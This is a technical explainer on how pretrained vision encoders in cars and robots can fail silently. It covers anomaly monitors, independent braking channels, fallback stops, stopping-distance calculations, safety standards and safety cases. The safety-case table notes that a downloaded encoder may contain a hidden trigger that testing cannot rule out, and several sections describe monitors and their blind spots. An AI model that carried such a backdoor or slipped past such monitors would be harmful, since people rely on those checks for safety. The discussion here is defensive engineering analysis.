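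The lower figure is more informative. Engineers can catch many out-of-range values without a camera, by comparing each reading with its permitted limits. A state from another scene consists of plausible readings that don't match the image, so a monitor can detect the swap only by comparing the state with the image. Some swaps may be hard to detect because two scenes can have similar arm positions, which makes the swapped state nearly correct.

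The test also corrupted the robot state and left the image intact, whereas an encoder failure does the reverse. The method might still detect an encoder that misplaces the arm, but probably not one that misses a person's hand on the table, because the joint readings contain no information about the hand until the arm touches it. Force readings would change at that point, but Singh and colleagues found that a single camera frame reveals little about force, so the method would have little to compare them with.

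A monitor of this kind also has to work when sensors are missing. A linear probe trained on embeddings from all the inputs explained 57 percent of the variation in the joint data. The same probe did worse than always predicting the average when it was applied to embeddings from images alone. Retraining it on image-only embeddings raised the explained variation to 30 percent. Builders will therefore probably need to calibrate a monitor separately for each combination of working sensors, because losing one sensor could otherwise disable the monitor too.

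Cars need a sensor, such as radar or lidar, that detects other road users. A simple monitor could raise an alarm whenever that sensor picks up a solid return in the planned path and the planner isn't slowing for it. This would work even if the encoder missed the object completely, but harmless returns would cause false alarms.

### Asking a second model

A second model can check whether a scene makes sense. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues developed this approach in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), which Xu and colleagues describe as using language-model embeddings to build fast anomaly classifiers. In such a system, software describes the scene in words, and a language model turns the description into an embedding. The monitor compares this embedding with those of normal scenes, again using a threshold. If the scene seems unusual, a slower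 language model can assess whether the difference matters.

Having a language model check a description of the scene suits cases where every object is familiar but the combination is odd, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. A distance monitor on image embeddings may not flag the truck, while a language model can infer that its lights don't control traffic. But if an encoder misses a pedestrian and the description comes from the same encoder, the language model receives a description of an ordinary, empty road. A separate encoder would help only to the extent that the two miss different things, which is doubtful if both are versions of SigLIP.

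### The driver as a monitor

In a supervised system such as Tesla's, the driver is also a monitor. Because drivers see the road directly rather than through the encoder, they may notice a stopped truck that the car has missed. But they may be distracted, as the Uber operator was by a phone, or have too little time to react, as in the NHTSA cases with late alerts.

At 100 km/h, a car needs about 56 metres to stop under firm braking and travels another 42 metres if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. An alert has to come at least 3.5 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. After a silent failure there is no alert, and the driver has to notice that the car isn't braking. If the car normally starts to slow 5 seconds before an obstacle, the driver has only about 1.5 seconds to realise that it hasn't, and even less if it usually brakes later.

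Tesla's Reality View may not reveal an encoder failure, because it shares its encoder features with the driving model. If the planner misses a fallen branch, the display may omit it too. This is an inference from the published design, not a reported failure. The display might also show an object that the driving model has failed to respond to, since the two models use the features differently.

According to Teslarati, Musk has said that Tesla can cut the picture's delay by roughly 35 percent by feeding newer encoder features into the display model while it is still drawing. The picture would be more current, but it would still depend on what the encoder had recorded. An ordinary camera image on the same screen would be a better check because it would bypass the encoder. The driver can also still see the branch through the windscreen.

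## Fallback behaviour and what safety standards require

A warning helps only if the vehicle or robot can still act safely. The mildest response to a doubtful image is to slow down or leave more room around other road users. A system can also hand control to a person, stop in a safe place, or let an independent safety channel overrule the planner.

Weak evidence can justify a mild response because the response causes little loss if it proves unnecessary. In the earlier example of a pedestrian in glare, the expected loss was 0.50 for driving on and 0.999 for stopping. If slowing down adds a loss of 0.05 and halves the expected loss from collisions, its expected loss is 0.30. Slowing down is better than driving on whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 0.02 percent. But the system has to detect the glare. If the embedding also matches that of an empty road in good light, the system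 has no signal for when to slow down.

### Stopping distances

A car at speed v that starts braking after a delay τ, with deceleration a, needs a distance of

vτ + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and braking at 7 m/s² takes about 45 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react adds about 38 metres. If the alert comes one second before impact, the car is 25 metres from the obstacle and hits it before the driver has started to brake. Automatic braking from the same point would reduce the impact speed to about 60 km/h.

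Slowing down early is more effective. In Theodoridis and colleagues' tests, probes detected pedestrians less reliably at 30 metres and beyond. If a car can rely on its encoder only up to 30 metres and starts braking half a second after detection, it can drive at up to 62 km/h and still stop in time. If it relies on a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the limit is 45 km/h.

Handing over to a driver takes much longer. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The system has to ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects a failure or an unplanned event such as bad weather. If the driver doesn't respond, the system stops the car, normally waiting at least 10 seconds after the request and aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². A car travelling at a steady 25 m/s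 covers 250 metres in those 10 seconds and another 78 metres while braking at 4 m/s². The system may slow the car during the request, and after a severe failure it may begin the stop immediately.

When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires emergency braking, at full force if necessary. Both requirements depend on detection, so a silent encoder failure triggers neither response unless another component detects the problem.

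### A separate channel that can brake

An independent safety channel can close this gap if it doesn't use the encoder. For example, a small program could calculate the deceleration needed to stop before the nearest solid radar or lidar return in the planned path, v²/(2d), where v is the vehicle's speed and d is the distance to the return. It would leave the planner in control until the required deceleration exceeded 5 m/s², then brake at 7 m/s². At 25 m/s it would intervene at 62.5 metres, which leaves about 0.7 seconds for processing and for the brakes to build up pressure. Intervening this late avoids many needless stops, because the planner has usually slowed the vehicle by then. Uber removed a channel of this kind when it disabled Volvo's emergency braking.

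Stopping can be dangerous. Another vehicle may hit a car that has stopped in a live lane, and Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the EU has since amended, requires a fully automated vehicle to stop in the safest possible place. The vehicle may move off only after its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. The regulation allows a remote operator to approve a manoeuvre but not to drive the vehicle. A system with a silently failing encoder might pass its self-checks.

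Regulators may also not learn how often such stops go wrong. In April 2026, the engineering association SAE noted that the draft UN rules for automated driving don't require companies to report a fallback stop completed in an unsafe location (proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026).

### Robots that can stop and robots that can't

A robot arm bolted to the floor can often just stop. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, which ISO revised in 2025, allows an arm to work near people if it stops before they can reach it. In simplified form, the required distance is

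S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C,

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the reaction time of the safety system, T_s the stopping time, B the robot's braking distance and C an allowance for measurement error and reach. With a person walking at 1.6 m/s, an arm moving at 1 m/s, times of 0.1 and 0.3 seconds, 0.15 metres of braking and an allowance of 0.2 metres, S is about 1.1 metres. If detection had to wait for one more cycle of a VLA that runs six times a second, S would grow by about 0.4 metres.

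Factories usually detect people near a robot arm with a laser scanner built and certified for safety. The arm then stops when someone comes too close, even if the vision encoder has missed them. But the scanner can't detect that the gripper is holding a knife, or that stopping the arm may keep someone pinned against a table.

Stopping is harder for a robot that carries a load or balances on legs. If an arm loses power, its brakes must hold the load and its gripper must stay closed. A 60-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 530 joules if it falls, as much as a 20-kilogram load dropped from 2.7 metres. To stop safely, it has to kneel or sit down, which takes time and working balance control. Joint and inertial sensors can provide most of the information for balance, but if the robot uses its cameras to place its feet, its fallback also depends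 on the encoder.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess machines in which machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. It is open to interpretation whether this includes a network whose weights no longer change after sale. A builder can avoid the question by using the encoder only to guide a robot's arm and using a scanner to protect people. The regulation also treats anyone who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer. This could include a factory that installs a new encoder, if the change creates a hazard the original maker hadn't planned for.

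### The dispute over radar and lidar

Extra sensors help because they fail in different conditions from cameras. Radar works in darkness and glare and loses little range in fog. Lidar measures distance directly and doesn't need daylight, although fog and dust weaken it. Neither needs a vision encoder to detect a solid object ahead.

Musk replies that sensors sometimes disagree, and the system then has to choose between them. This is a real drawback. Suppose a camera system misses one obstacle in 1,000 and causes one needless stop every 10,000 kilometres, while a radar misses one in ten and causes ten needless stops over the same distance. If the car brakes whenever either detects something, and their errors are independent, it misses only one obstacle in 10,000 but makes 11 needless stops instead of the camera's one. If it brakes only when both detect something, it makes almost no needless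 stops but misses about one obstacle in ten.

The Tempe crash gives some support to the argument for using only cameras. Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions in part because radar and lidar classified her differently. But Uber fixed that fault without removing a sensor.

A better rule than either of these is to weight each sensor by its reliability in the current conditions, so that radar counts for more in glare. This requires the car to detect the glare, and NHTSA's investigation concerns Tesla's alleged failure to do that. The safety channel described above is simpler, because it acts only on a solid return when little time remains. It would still brake for some harmless objects, and a driver following closely could hit the car. A well-trained camera system might therefore do better alone in good visibility, but probably not in glare, fog or dust.

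### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a memory error or a software bug. It allows a supplier to develop a component before knowing which car will use it, as a "safety element out of context". The supplier documents its assumed requirements and conditions, and the car maker checks that they hold in the vehicle. The developer of an encoder trained on internet photos has usually made no such assumptions about driving. There is no agreed specification of what the embedding should record about a pedestrian 40 metres away, so the car maker has nothing to check the embedding against.

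The standard also lets engineers split a demanding safety requirement between two channels, but only if the channels are sufficiently independent. That condition would be hard to meet with two networks that share an encoder.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction. A frozen encoder that fails to distinguish a pedestrian from glare is still computing what its weights specify, so this standard fits silent failure better. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun, that turn a weakness into a hazard, then try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The EU regulation similarly treats missed detections and disturbances such as fog and shadows as matters of operational safety, separate from faults.

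Priyadershi and Frtunikj say that automotive safety standards don't yet cover driving VLAs, so they use ISO 21448 as the closest available framework. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, does cover AI in road vehicles generally. It extends the two older standards to errors in a model's output, and developers who follow it are expected to justify their choice of data throughout development. A car maker can do that for its own driving data but not for an encoder's pretraining photos, which it never saw.

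UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument must cover and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for perception.

### The new UN rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a framework for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring of vehicles on the road (UN News, 2026). Japan's representative said the rules rely more on these requirements and on the safety case than on pass/fail tests (session summary in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

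Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft doesn't set one performance figure that every vehicle must reach. Siddartha Khastgir says in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that the approach is also technology neutral. A company could therefore argue for cameras alone, but it would need supporting evidence about glare and fog.

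The framework consists of two texts, and neither binds every country yet. One will be UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles under UN rules. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July that it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation that the United States helped to write. Countries that signed the underlying agreement are expected to start bringing it into national law or explain in writing why they can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China has its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, as GlobalAutoRegs reports.

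The framework doesn't cover driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) therefore falls outside it. In countries that use UN approvals, driver assistance systems come under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which leaves the driver responsible.

### A safety case for an encoder from elsewhere

A car maker that downloads an encoder can test its behaviour but can't reconstruct how it came to behave that way. The table shows how this limitation affects claims that a safety case would probably need.

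| Claim | Can the vehicle maker support it? | After a change of encoder |
|---|---|---|
| The car runs the weights that were tested | Yes, by comparing files | Repeat |
| The encoder is fast enough | Yes, by measuring it on the car's computer | Repeat |
| The car brakes for pedestrians in listed conditions | Yes, up to a stated error rate | Repeat with the whole system |
| The monitor catches enough failures | Only for the conditions tested | Recalibrate, then repeat |
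| Pretraining included enough unusual road users | No, unless the developer discloses the data | Ask the new developer |
| Pretraining did not include the test images | Only if the images are new and private | Check again |
| The encoder has no hidden trigger | No, tests can't rule it out | Open again |
| Two channels fail independently | Partly, by tracing shared parts and disturbing each channel | Repeat if either channel uses the encoder |

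The error rate a maker can claim depends on the number of tests. By the rule used earlier for merged frames, a claim that the car misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 needs about 3,000 independent scenes without a miss. Each condition needs its own 3,000 scenes, so 20 combinations of weather, light and road type would need 60,000. The EU regulation mentions an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Showing that a car meets this target by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or roughly eight years for 1,000 cars driving 10 hours a day.

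Simulation can supply many of the scenes, but a pretrained encoder may produce different embeddings for a rendered street than for a real one, even when the rendering looks realistic to a person. Changes proposed in June 2026 to the global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation tool. For an encoder, this documentation should include how embeddings differ between matched real and simulated scenes.

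Replacing the encoder invalidates most of the perception evidence, even if the new one scores better on general tests. This includes the monitor's test results, because the monitor's stored examples and thresholds came from the old embeddings. Engineers can quickly replay recorded scenes through the new system, but they also need closed-loop tests. If they used those scenes to choose among several encoders, they need fresh ones too, because the chosen encoder's score may be partly luck. Evidence about the brakes or a separate radar channel can remain valid as long as those parts and their connections stay the same.

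The EU regulation requires the vehicle to record safety-related events in a way that identifies the software running at the time. If every encoder change produced a new software version, investigators could tell which encoder the vehicle was running when it crashed, which they often can't do from the public US records.

### Choosing test scenes with the same encoder

Developers have millions of recorded frames and can't label them all, so they use encoders to search them. *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2023) examines whether CLIP could label pedestrians by attributes such as age, clothing colour or glasses. Engineers can use such labels to check whether a dataset covers the intended conditions and whether a detector does worse on some groups. The paper also describes Domino, which groups images by their CLIP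 embeddings to look for weak spots.

If the car uses the same encoder, the search may miss the same scenes the car misses. Suppose a million frames include 200 of pedestrians in glare, and the encoder gives 150 of them the embedding of an empty road. A search for "pedestrian in glare" finds at most the other 50. The car may brake correctly in all 50 and appear to have a perfect record, although it would fail in three-quarters of the 200. Grouping by embedding has the same weakness, because the 150 frames end up among thousands of empty roads where the car does well on average. Gannamaneni and colleagues didn't test this effect, and its size in practice is unknown.

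Teams can reduce the problem by selecting scenes another way, such as with lidar returns, moments when a driver braked, or a differently trained encoder. Tong and colleagues found CLIP's confusions by comparing it with DINOv2. Teams can also label random frames, which doesn't depend on any encoder but is slow to turn up rare events. In this example, a random sample of 10,000 frames would contain about two pedestrians in glare.
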